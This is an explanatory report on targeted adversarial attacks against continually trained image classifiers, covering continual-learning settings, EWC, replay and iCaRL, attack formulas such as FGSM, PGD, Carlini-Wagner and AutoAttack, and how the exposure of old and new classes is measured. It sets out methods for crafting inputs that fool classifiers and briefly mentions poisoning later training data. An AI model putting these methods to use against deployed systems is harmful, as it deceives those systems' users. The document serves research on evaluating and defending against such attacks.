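# Targeted adversarial attacks on old and new classes in continually trained image classifiers

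## What are continual learning and targeted adversarial attacks?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. For an image classifier, a task is usually a batch of classes. The network learns a few kinds of object, then a few more, and should eventually recognise all of them. A targeted adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained model output a specific wrong class chosen by the attacker. A network that learns in batches tends to forget some of what it learned early, and the early classes may also be easier to attack.

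Researchers often split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, by class into a sequence of tasks, as *Dendritic Self-Organizing Maps for Continual Learning* (2021) does for one of its benchmarks. For example, a classifier might learn two classes in each of five tasks, starting with airplane and automobile, then bird and cat, deer and dog, frog and horse, and finally ship and truck. After the fifth task, ship and truck are the new classes and the other eight are old, with airplane and automobile the oldest.

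### Why networks forget

Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When the network trains on birds and cats, each update changes the weights to reduce the error on those two classes. The calculation doesn't include the error on airplanes, so the weights drift away from the values that worked for airplanes. The result is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

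*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks drastically forgot old material after only a little training on new material. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed during training, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity. Mixing is also the obvious cure, and engineers in industry do tend to retrain from scratch on all the data, but this is computationally demanding. Continual learning research looks for methods that need less computation, though methods that preserve old knowledge often make the network slower to learn anything new.

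### Three settings, and the wrong answers each allows

Two experiments can use the same images in the same order and still pose different problems, depending on what the model must predict at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) distinguished three settings in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, and most later work has kept their names for them. The distinction matters for attacks because it determines which mistakes a model can make.

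In the **task-incremental** setting, the tester tells the model which task each image comes from. If an airplane image is labeled "task one", the model chooses only between airplane and automobile. The network typically has a separate set of outputs for each task, and only the set for the named task is active. Inactive outputs get a probability of exactly zero, so no change to the image can make the model answer "ship", and the only possible wrong answer is automobile.

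In the **domain-incremental** setting, the model is not told which task an image comes from, but all tasks share the same outputs. With the example split, the model would have two outputs, one for the first class of each pair (airplane, bird, deer, frog and ship) and one for the second (the remaining five classes). An airplane still has only one possible wrong output, which covers both automobile and truck. An attacker can therefore flip the output but cannot target a new class rather than an old one.

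In the **class-incremental** setting, the model must choose among all ten classes without being given the task. An airplane now has nine possible wrong labels, eight of them from other tasks. This is the only setting where it makes sense to ask how easily an attack can make the model label an airplane as a ship, or the reverse. It is also by far the hardest setting for continual learning.

### How the main methods limit forgetting

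One family of methods penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the network learns a new task, it minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ\* is its value at the end of the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which estimates how sharply the old task's error would rise if that weight moved. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, stiffer for the weights that matter more. Synaptic intelligence (SI), from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, uses the same kind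 of spring but sets its stiffness differently. EWC estimates importance in a separate step after each task, whereas SI keeps a running account during training and credits each weight with its share of the fall in error.

Distillation constrains the network's outputs rather than its individual weights. In *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF; Li and Hoiem, 2016), the trainer first runs the new images through the existing network and records its responses for the old tasks. The trainer then teaches the network the new labels while keeping it able to reproduce those responses, which requires no old images.

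Replay methods continue to train the classifier on old classes as it learns new ones. In experience replay, the trainer keeps a small store of old examples, called the replay memory, and mixes them into each later task. iCaRL also keeps such a store, but uses it for classification as well as training. It averages the network's internal features over the stored examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Generative replay trains a second network to imitate old images instead of storing them, and the previous version of the classifier labels the imitations.

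How well these methods work depends heavily on the setting. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) compares them on two benchmarks. Split MNIST divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two classes each, and Split CIFAR-100 divides photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. The methods with a replay memory could store 100 examples per class. The figures below are test accuracies in percent after the last task, averaged over all tasks.

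| Method | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 8.2 |
| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 8.1 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 25.6 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 9.7 |
| Experience replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 37.6 |
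| iCaRL | – | – | 92.5 | 37.8 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 49.8 |

The class-incremental score of 19.9 is about what a network would get by classifying the last two digits correctly and the other eight wrongly, so EWC and SI, at 20.6 and 21.2, preserved almost nothing. These scores are consistent with the original EWC result, because Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested on permuted MNIST, where EWC works and every task has the same ten digits with the pixels shuffled in a new way. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that EWC forgot much less than plain training, though it learned new tasks slightly less well. But permuted MNIST never requires a network to tell an old class from a new one, and van de Ven and colleagues suggest in their 2022 comparison that this is where weight penalties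 fail. A network that learned to distinguish airplanes from automobiles, and later ships from trucks, has never had to distinguish airplanes from ships. Protecting old weights doesn't provide that comparison, but replay does, because stored airplanes and new ships appear in the same training batches.

If a class-incremental model already misclassifies nearly every airplane, an attack on airplanes can barely lower its accuracy on that class.

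### From adversarial examples to targeted attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and their attack was already targeted. For an image x and a chosen label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network classify x + r as l while keeping x + r a valid image. In one demonstration, the network classified a series of unrelated photographs, altered this way, as ostriches.

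Such changes mislead a network far more than random noise does. The same researchers added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified about half correctly. It classified none correctly when the changes were adversarial, even though they were only about one-sixteenth as large.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that also yields a fast attack. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n. These small changes add up because they all push the score the same way, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072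 values, so moving each by 8/255 shifts the score by about 96 times the average weight size. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the attack to work. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, one such step with ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87%.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Some papers measure it in pixel levels from 0 to 255 and others on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255 on the second.

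**The one-step attack.** Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when the network gives label y a low probability for image x. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇J, gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each pixel. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights; an attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The original fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is untargeted: it *adds* ε times the sign of the gradient for the true label, which pushes the image away from its own class and lets it land anywhere. The targeted version, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, is

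x' = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, target))

To make a classifier label an image of an airplane as "ship", the attacker computes the loss for the label "ship" and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the loss.

**Projected gradient descent.** One big step relies on the gradient at the starting image, which may be a poor guide a little further on. An iterated attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the attacker sets it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the usual yardstick. They write it in untargeted form:

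xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. A targeted attack uses the target label and changes the plus sign to a minus. Taking several steps can be much more effective than taking one. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, aiming each image at the class the network rated least likely. With a budget of 8 pixel levels, the network still classified 27.2% of images correctly after a single-step attack and 1.8% after the iterated attack. These figures count any wrong answer as a success, so they do not show how often the network chose the target class.

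Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Later work qualified this conclusion, as discussed below in the account of AutoAttack.

**The Carlini-Wagner attack.** In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) looked for the smallest change to an image that reaches the target class, rather than fixing a budget. Their attack minimizes the size of the change plus a constant times the gap between the highest score of any other class and the target's score. The gap term stops decreasing once the target leads by a margin that the attacker sets, which can be zero. The attacker searches for the smallest constant that still gives a success. The result is a distance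 for each image.

That distance depends a great deal on the target. On handwritten digits, with a network that had learned all ten classes together, the average change was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. Because this threefold spread occurs even when no classes are old or new, any comparison between old and new targets has to account for it.

**AutoAttack.** Weak attacks make models look safer than they are. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness results to PGD with a badly chosen step size, or to networks so confident that the gradient of the usual loss shrinks to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. They introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that have no settings to tune. Two are improved forms of PGD,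 one of which uses a new loss that avoids this vanishing gradient. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack. For 13 of them, robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) was more than ten points lower than the original papers had reported.

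Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and it has become the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), ranks by it. AutoAttack has two drawbacks for old and new classes. Its final score counts any wrong answer, so it does not record whether an airplane became a ship or a bird, even though two of its attacks try nine targets per image. Its new loss also divides by a quantity that involves the third-highest output, which does not exist for a model with two outputs, so with the example split the standard version fits only the class-incremental setting.

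### What the attacker has, and what the attacker changes

All the gradient formulas above assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and weights. Carlini and Wagner argued that this assumption is realistic because an attacker without access to the network can often train a substitute and attack that.

Substitutes work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Transfer is far from complete, though, and transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, which had trained on attacked images to resist them, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and 64% against attacks made without direct access to the network. Kurakin and colleagues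 found that images from iterated attacks transfer somewhat less well than images from one-step attacks. In continual learning, the substitute may be an earlier version of the same model that an attacker copied before the latest update.

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, limit the term "adversarial attack" to changes made at test time, which leave the model and its training data untouched. An attack on the training data is different because it changes the model itself. Someone who can slip altered images into a later task damages the model for every later user. A model that keeps training gives an attacker a new chance to do this with each task, while a model that trains once gives only one.

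### Old classes as sources and as targets

A class can be easier to attack as a source or as a target, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The source class is the true class of the image, and the target class is the one the attacker wants the model to output. Airplane is the source when an attacker alters a photograph of an airplane so that the model outputs "ship". A system that watches for airplanes would then miss a real one. Airplane is the target when the attacker alters a photograph of a ship so that the model outputs "airplane", and the same system would raise a false alarm.

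A class can be very exposed as a source but hard to reach as a target. For example, a class-incremental model with no protection against forgetting labels nearly every image "ship" or "truck". It misclassifies airplane images even without an attack, but airplane may be the hardest class for an attacker to make it predict.

Many experiments blur the distinction, often through the choice of target. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs of source and target. After the fifth task of the example, 16 of these pairs run from an old class to a new one, 16 run from a new class to an old one, 56 are between old classes, and two are between the new classes, ship and truck. If each image is given a random wrong target, that target is an old class eight times in nine for a ship and seven times in nine for an airplane, which is itself an old class. Most "attacks on an old class" in such an experiment therefore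 don't involve a new class.

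## How is the exposure of an old class measured?

The most detailed measure is the attack's success rate for each pair of source and target class. Other measures average over classes, tasks or successive versions of the model, which hides the differences between them. The old class can be more exposed by one sound measure and the new class by another.

### Success rates

Let f be the model after its last task. An experimenter takes N test images of a source class s, alters each image x into an image x' aimed at a target class t, and computes

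success(s → t) = (number of images with f(x') = t) / N

For ten classes, these rates fill a ten-by-ten table with an empty diagonal. The airplane row gives the rates at which airplane images are misclassified as each of the other classes, and the airplane column gives the rates at which images of other classes are misclassified as airplanes. Sometimes only one direction matters. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that defenders in malware detection may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign.

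Untargeted attacks can't fill this table, because they stop at whichever error they find. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted attacks on 19 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the images were misclassified into only a few wrong classes. An airplane misclassified as "ship" might have been almost as easy to push into "bird", but an untargeted attack wouldn't show that.

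The choice of N matters more in continual learning than elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether an image must be classified correctly before the attack. If N includes every airplane image, then an airplane that the model already labels "ship" counts as a success, although the attacker did nothing. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, therefore count only images that the final model gets right without an attack:

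ASR(a → T) = #{x in D₁..ₐ : f_T(x) = y and f_T(x'ₐ) ≠ y} / #{x in D₁..ₐ : f_T(x) = y}

Here # means "the number of", y is the true class, f_T is the model after the last task T, and x'ₐ is the image as altered by an attacker who has the model from task a. D₁..ₐ contains the test images of all classes learned up to task a. When a equals T, the attack is directly on the current model. Kim and Lee's attacks are untargeted, but replacing "≠ y" with "= t" gives the version targeted at class t.

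The set of images in this formula changes with a. With five tasks of two digits each, an attacker from task one is scored on the two oldest classes and an attacker from task five on all ten. A difference between their success rates therefore partly reflects which classes each was scored on.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, average over every later version of the model. Their "sustainable attack success rate" is

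SASR = (1 / (M·C)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[fᵢ(xⱼ + δ) = t]

where f₁ to f_M are the models after each of M tasks, C is the number of test images, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attacker adds the same change δ to every image and always aims at the same target t, which Liu and colleagues pick from the first ten classes learned. The rate thus measures the exposure of an old class as a target.

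The average includes f₁, the model that the attacker used to make δ. For Liu and colleagues' attack, the rate over their two datasets is 39.9% with f₁ and 35.45% without it. C covers all test images, including those the model misclassified, so an image that the model already labelled t counts as a success even if δ has no effect. The average also doesn't show when an attack stops working. An attack that works on every image for the first five of ten models and on none for the last five scores 50%, and so does an attack that works on half the images for all ten.

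### Accuracy that survives an attack

Researchers who build defences usually report robust accuracy instead. Write RA(i, j) for the share of task j's test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack after it has learned task i. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, summarise the change over time as robust backward transfer:

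R-BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σₜ [RA(T, t) − RA(t, t)], for t = 1 to T − 1

Each term compares a task's robust accuracy at the end of training with its value just after the model learned that task. The result is usually negative, and a value closer to zero means less robustness forgetting.

Mi, Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, reverse the sign and start from the best earlier value:

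forgetting = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σⱼ [maxₗ RA(l, j) − RA(T, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1 and l = 1 to T − 1

Suppose a task has a robust accuracy of 40% when the model first learns it, 45% one task later and 10% at the end. It contributes −30 points to robust backward transfer and 35 points to forgetting.

Both figures can make an undefended model look good, because a model can't lose robustness it never had. Mi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in five tasks with a replay memory of 200 images. Without a defence, the network forgot 12.60 points of robust accuracy, and with adversarial training (training on attacked images with their correct labels) it forgot 69.58. But the undefended network ended with an average robust accuracy of 0.27%, compared with 17.86% for the adversarially trained one. The undefended network forgot less because its best robust accuracy on the earlier tasks had averaged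 only about 13%.

The final average can also hide a difference in robustness between old and new classes. A model that remembers only its newest task has an average accuracy of at most 100/T percent, or 20% for five tasks, and Cho and colleagues found that most methods without a replay memory ended close to this limit. A model with a robust accuracy of 80% on the newest task and zero on the other four has an average of 16%, which is the largest age gap possible at that average. A model with 16% on every task has the same average but no age gap.

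Khan and colleagues, whose study bears most directly on old and new classes, report this kind of average over tasks rather than a success rate per pair. They label the entries in their table as reductions in accuracy, but some may be the accuracy left after the attack. For elastic weight consolidation in the task-incremental setting, the entry for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack is 98.5%, exactly the accuracy before the attack. The attack therefore reduced accuracy to zero if the entry is a reduction, or had no effect if it is the accuracy left. For iCaRL in the class-incremental setting, accuracy was 90.4% before the same attack and the entry is 0.1%, which is plausible only as the accuracy left.

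### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter tests the class-incremental model from the running example on 1,000 airplane images and 1,000 ship images. Airplane is an old class, and the model classifies 300 of its images correctly. The attack makes the model classify 240 of those 300 as ships. Ship is a new class, and the model classifies 900 of its images correctly. The attack makes the model classify 630 of those 900 as airplanes. The model's predictions for all other images stay the same.

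| Measure | Airplane (old) → ship | Ship (new) → airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 30% | 90% |
| Success among correctly classified images | 80% | 70% |
| Fall in accuracy | 24 points | 63 points |
| Robust accuracy | 6% | 27% |

The old class looks more exposed when measured by success rate, but the new class looks much more exposed when measured by the fall in accuracy. The fall equals the accuracy before the attack multiplied by the success rate, which gives 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for the old class and 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 for the new one. The old class loses less because its accuracy was only 30% before the attack. Robust accuracy also makes the old class look more exposed, but most of the difference comes from ordinary forgetting, which had already lowered accuracy on the airplanes by 70 points.

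The right measure depends on what someone wants to know. The success rate is the chance that an attacker can overturn a correct answer, while the fall in accuracy shows how many correct answers the system would lose under attack. Neither is informative without the accuracy before the attack.

Even the success rates are not fully comparable. The 300 airplanes are only those the model still classifies correctly after forgetting, and they may be unusually clear pictures or may lie just inside the boundary of their class, whereas the 900 ships are nearly the whole class. An experimenter can reduce this problem by attacking the same airplane images just after task one and again after task five, and counting only those that the model classified correctly both times. With 300 images, the 80% success rate also has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. If the model had classified only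 30 airplanes correctly, the margin would be about 14 points, and a ten-point gap would be little evidence of a real difference.

The example also changes the ages of the source and target classes together, since airplane → ship goes from an old class to a new one and ship → airplane goes from new to old. The 80% could mean that airplane images are easy to move out of their class or that "ship" is an easy target. Comparing airplane → ship with truck → ship keeps the target fixed and varies the age of the source. Comparing airplane → ship with airplane → automobile keeps the source fixed and varies the age of the target. These pairs also differ in ways other than age, so a reliable comparison needs averages over many pairs.

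### A budget that defeats every class

At a budget of 8/255, PGD usually reduces an undefended network's accuracy to zero. Mi and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0.00% for an ordinary network that had learned all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once and classified 91.81% of clean images correctly. When accuracy is zero for every class, no gap between old and new classes can appear. Suppose a typical airplane image needs a change of 2/255 to be classified as a ship, and a typical ship image needs 4/255 to be classified as an airplane. On the same model, an attack at 3/255 would show a large difference between the two classes, and an attack at 8/255 would show almost none.

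The alternative is to measure the smallest change that works, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. *AttackBench* (2024) classes such attacks as minimum-norm, and attacks like PGD as fixed-budget. For a chosen target, the quantity of interest is

d(x, t) = the smallest size of δ for which f(x + δ) = t

An experimenter can report the mean or median of d for each pair of classes. Sorting the images by d also gives the success rate at every budget, which Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting as a curve.

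Comparing classes by their curves over a range of budgets is safer than comparing them at a single budget, because two curves can cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked published defences at different budgets and found that nearly every defence changed places. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five positions when the budget limited the overall length of the change rather than the change to each pixel. The paper compared models, not classes, but the curves of two classes in one model could cross in the same way.

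The smallest successful change is hard to measure exactly, because an attack may find a larger one. The measured distance is therefore an upper bound on the true distance. Scionis and colleagues also count any wrong class as a success, even when they steer the attack toward a target, so their distance is not the distance to a particular class such as "ship". Forgetting also affects the measurement, because an image that the model already misclassifies has a distance of zero if any error counts. In the worked example, the model misclassifies 700 of the 1,000 airplanes before any attack, so the median distance for the class is zero.

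### Weak attacks and masked gradients

An attack may fail because it is weak, even if the model is not robust. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are missing, too small or too noisy to guide an attacker, even though small changes to the image would still fool the model. The vanishing gradients that AutoAttack's new loss avoids are one example. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' tests, a network classified 52.33% of images correctly under a strong attack with the usual loss, but 7.54% when they changed only the attack's loss.

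The choice of attack also affects how robust a continual learner appears. Kim and Lee attacked a replay method called GDumb on CIFAR-100, with direct access to the final model. The one-step attack succeeded on 80.2% of correctly classified images, PGD on 94.4% and AutoAttack on 96.8%.

Carlini and colleagues give several checks for a faulty attack:

- An iterated attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack.
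- A larger budget should never lower the success rate.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference.
- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't.

Kim and Lee's results on handwritten digits fail the first check because, against GDumb, the one-step attack succeeded on 13.1% of images and PGD on 12.7%. This is probably because their PGD took 40 steps, each one-fortieth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

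Another of Carlini and colleagues' checks needs care with old classes. They expect any attack to succeed every time if the change to the image is unlimited, because the attacker could replace the image with a real example of the target class. This assumes that the model recognises the target class. A model that has forgotten airplanes may not label even a real airplane "airplane", so an unlimited attack toward that class may fail without being faulty.

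Weak attacks are most misleading here if they are weak on some classes and not on others. Mi and colleagues argue that continual learning distorts gradients because the network overfits the few old images in its replay memory. Its gradients then point in different directions from those of a network trained on all classes together. The mismatch shrank when they enlarged the memory from 200 images to 5,120. An attacker may still be able to use the distorted gradients. For the adversarially trained network with the small memory, accuracy was 17.86% under PGD and 16.94% under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. So PGD missed little on average, though the 0.92-point gap is averaged over five tasks and could be as large as 4.6 points on one of them. Running the checks separately for each class would show whether PGD is weaker on some classes than on others.

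### Class order

In most experiments, the classifier learns the classes in the order the dataset numbers them. Khan and colleagues, for example, used the digits in numerical order. The same classes are therefore old in every run, so an experimenter can't tell whether a class is easy to attack because it is old or because of what it depicts.

CIFAR-10 classes differ considerably in how vulnerable they are to attack, even when no class is old or new. Schwinn and colleagues compared the 17 most robust networks in their collection, all trained on the ten classes together. Under attack, the networks often still classified airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks correctly, but mostly misclassified birds, cats, deer and dogs. In the usual task order, these four animals fall in the middle tasks, while the first and last tasks contain only vehicles. Comparing task two with task five would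 therefore make older classes look weaker for a reason unrelated to age.

Adversarial training enlarges such differences. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that the gaps between CIFAR-10 classes were small under ordinary training but severe under adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the error on unattacked images far more for cats and dogs than for automobiles and ships, and it reduced the error under attack less for cats and dogs.

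Class order also affects the choice of pairs. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacked networks mainly confuse certain pairs of classes in both directions, including airplane with ship and automobile with truck. In the usual order, each of these pairs joins one of the oldest classes to one of the newest. An experimenter who tests only airplane and ship will find high success rates, but a network trained on all the classes at once would probably show them too.

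Some classes are easier to attack than others, regardless of when the model learns them. To control for this, researchers can train the model many times with the classes in different orders, so that each class is sometimes old and sometimes new. They can then compare airplanes learned first with airplanes learned last. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) used 20 random orders of the CIFAR-10 classes for this reason in a different experiment, noting that cats are easier to attack than airplanes. A partial correction that requires less training is to train one network on all classes together, measure the same class pairs, and subtract its results from those of the continually trained network.

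Three orders may not be enough, judging by studies of ordinary forgetting. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) compares three orders of the CIFAR-100 classes for Learning without Forgetting and reports clearly worse forgetting when each task contained similar classes. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) tests five random orders. On CIFAR-100, accuracy for one type of network ranged only from 28.8% to 31.9%, but in another setting four orders gave between 20.9% and 24.4%, and the fifth gave 14.2%.

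*Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* (2025) cites a theoretical reason to expect this, a formula for the expected forgetting of a linear model. One of its terms is a weighted sum of the squared distances between the ideal weights for each task and those for every later task. Rearranging the classes changes those distances and how much each one counts. None of these three works includes attacks on its models, so they don't measure the size of the effect on attack success.

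### More classes, more ways to be wrong

After task one, the example model has two classes, so an airplane has one possible wrong label. After task five, an airplane has nine possible wrong labels. The margin for a wrong class j is the model's score for the true class minus its score for j. An untargeted attack succeeds when any margin becomes negative. If the model gained a new class and all its old scores stayed the same, an untargeted attack could only become easier, because it would have one more margin that it could make negative.

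Adding a class does not directly help an attack on a fixed target. To make the classifier label an airplane as an automobile, the attacker must raise the automobile score above every other score. A new class adds another score to exceed, so with the old scores unchanged the attack could only become harder. Croce and Hein draw the same distinction in AutoAttack, where the targeted version of FAB uses only the boundary between the true class and the target, while the untargeted version uses the boundaries with all the other classes.

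In practice the old scores do change. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that networks with more classes were easier to attack, using three image datasets and various attacks. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the same on handwritten digits with the one-step attack, even with the total number of training images held fixed. These results don't separate the effect of the extra wrong answers from the effect of changes in the existing boundaries.

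Qian and colleagues trained networks on the same CIFAR-10 images with between two and ten labels, merging some of the classes into a single "other" class. They counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of one chosen class. Robustness still fell as the number of labels rose. Going from ten labels to six helped little, but networks with four or two were clearly more robust. So extra classes can indirectly weaken a boundary that they don't share. However, the networks had all their data from the start, and the test doesn't isolate a single fixed target, because an image of the chosen class could become any other class.

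This affects comparisons over time more than comparisons within one model. In the final model, airplane and ship each have nine alternative classes. Robust backward transfer, however, compares a task's robust accuracy at the end with its value when the model had fewer classes. In the class-incremental setting, part of any decline may therefore come from the added classes rather than the task's age. Measuring airplane → automobile after each task avoids most of this problem because both classes are present from the beginning and the target never changes.

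## Are earlier-learned classes easier to attack than recent ones?

No published experiment has convincingly shown that earlier-learned classes are easier to attack than recent ones. Khan and colleagues first made the claim in a study of handwritten digits, posted in 2022 and revised in 2023. Their results better support a weaker claim, that an attacker can make an undefended continual learner misclassify images of almost any class, old or new. Their evidence on class age consists of charts, and parts of their tables are ambiguous. In later studies on photographs, attacks also usually succeed, but the results are averaged over all classes, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of old and new classes.

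### The digit experiments

Khan and colleagues split the MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each, in numerical order, so 0 and 1 are the oldest classes in every run and 8 and 9 are the newest. They used code that van de Ven and Tolias had released with their comparison of the three settings. The classifier in that comparison is a small network with two hidden layers of 400 units, trained for 2,000 steps on each task.

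The study covers eight methods. Five are familiar from the background above: elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence (SI), Learning without Forgetting (LwF), generative replay and iCaRL. The other three are:

- **Online EWC**, which replaces EWC's separate penalty for each earlier task with a single penalty tied to the weights after the latest one.
- **Context-dependent gating (XdG)**, which switches off a random subset of the hidden units for each task.
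- **Generative replay with distillation**, which labels each imitation image with the old network's probabilities for all classes instead of its single best guess.

Khan and colleagues attacked the trained networks with the one-step FGSM attack, projected gradient descent (PGD) and, in the task- and class-incremental settings, the Carlini-Wagner attack. They ran targeted and untargeted versions of each. The tables give accuracies averaged over tasks, from 20 runs with different random seeds. The charts show results for each task, averaged over ten runs, with a panel for each target label.

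iCaRL is the only method in the class-incremental table. This is a serious limitation, because only the class-incremental setting lets an attacker choose between an old target and a new one. Seven of the eight methods therefore provide no clear evidence about attacks between old and new classes.

The table below gives the printed entries for the domain- and class-incremental settings, in percent.

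| Method | Before attack | FGSM, untargeted | FGSM, targeted | PGD, untargeted | PGD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain-incremental** | | | | | |
| EWC | 78.6 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 |
| Online EWC | 78.2 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 4.7 | 34.8 |
| SI | 66.3 | 0.1 | 18.9 | 16.4 | 46.4 |
| XdG | 67.0 | 0.3 | 18.8 | 11.5 | 40.4 |
| LwF | 73.6 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 32.6 |
| Generative replay | 96.3 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
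| Generative replay with distillation | 96.4 | 0.9 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 29.2 |
| **Class-incremental** | | | | | |
| iCaRL | 90.4 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 27.8 |

For iCaRL, the entries are 0.1 for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack and 10.0 for the targeted version. In the task-incremental setting, EWC classified 98.5% of images correctly before the attacks. Its entries for targeted attacks are 32.0 for FGSM, 83.8 for PGD and 77.6 for Carlini-Wagner.

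### Are the entries losses or what was left?

In their captions, Khan and colleagues describe the entries in all three tables as drops in accuracy. They do so in both the original and the revision, so the earlier version doesn't clarify what the numbers mean.

For iCaRL, the captions are almost certainly wrong, because a 0.1-point drop under the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack would mean the attack nearly always failed on an undefended network.

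The targeted entry supports the same conclusion. If the attack made the network label every test image as the target digit, the network would be correct only on the roughly one in ten images that show that digit, so accuracy averaged over the ten targets would be 10%. The reported value is 10.0, with a spread of only 0.41.

The domain-incremental entries also appear to be the accuracy remaining after the attack. If they were drops in accuracy, the untargeted one-step attack would not have lowered the accuracy of EWC and LwF, while the targeted version would have lowered it by 18 or 19 points. That would be surprising, because an untargeted attack is easier, since any error counts as success.

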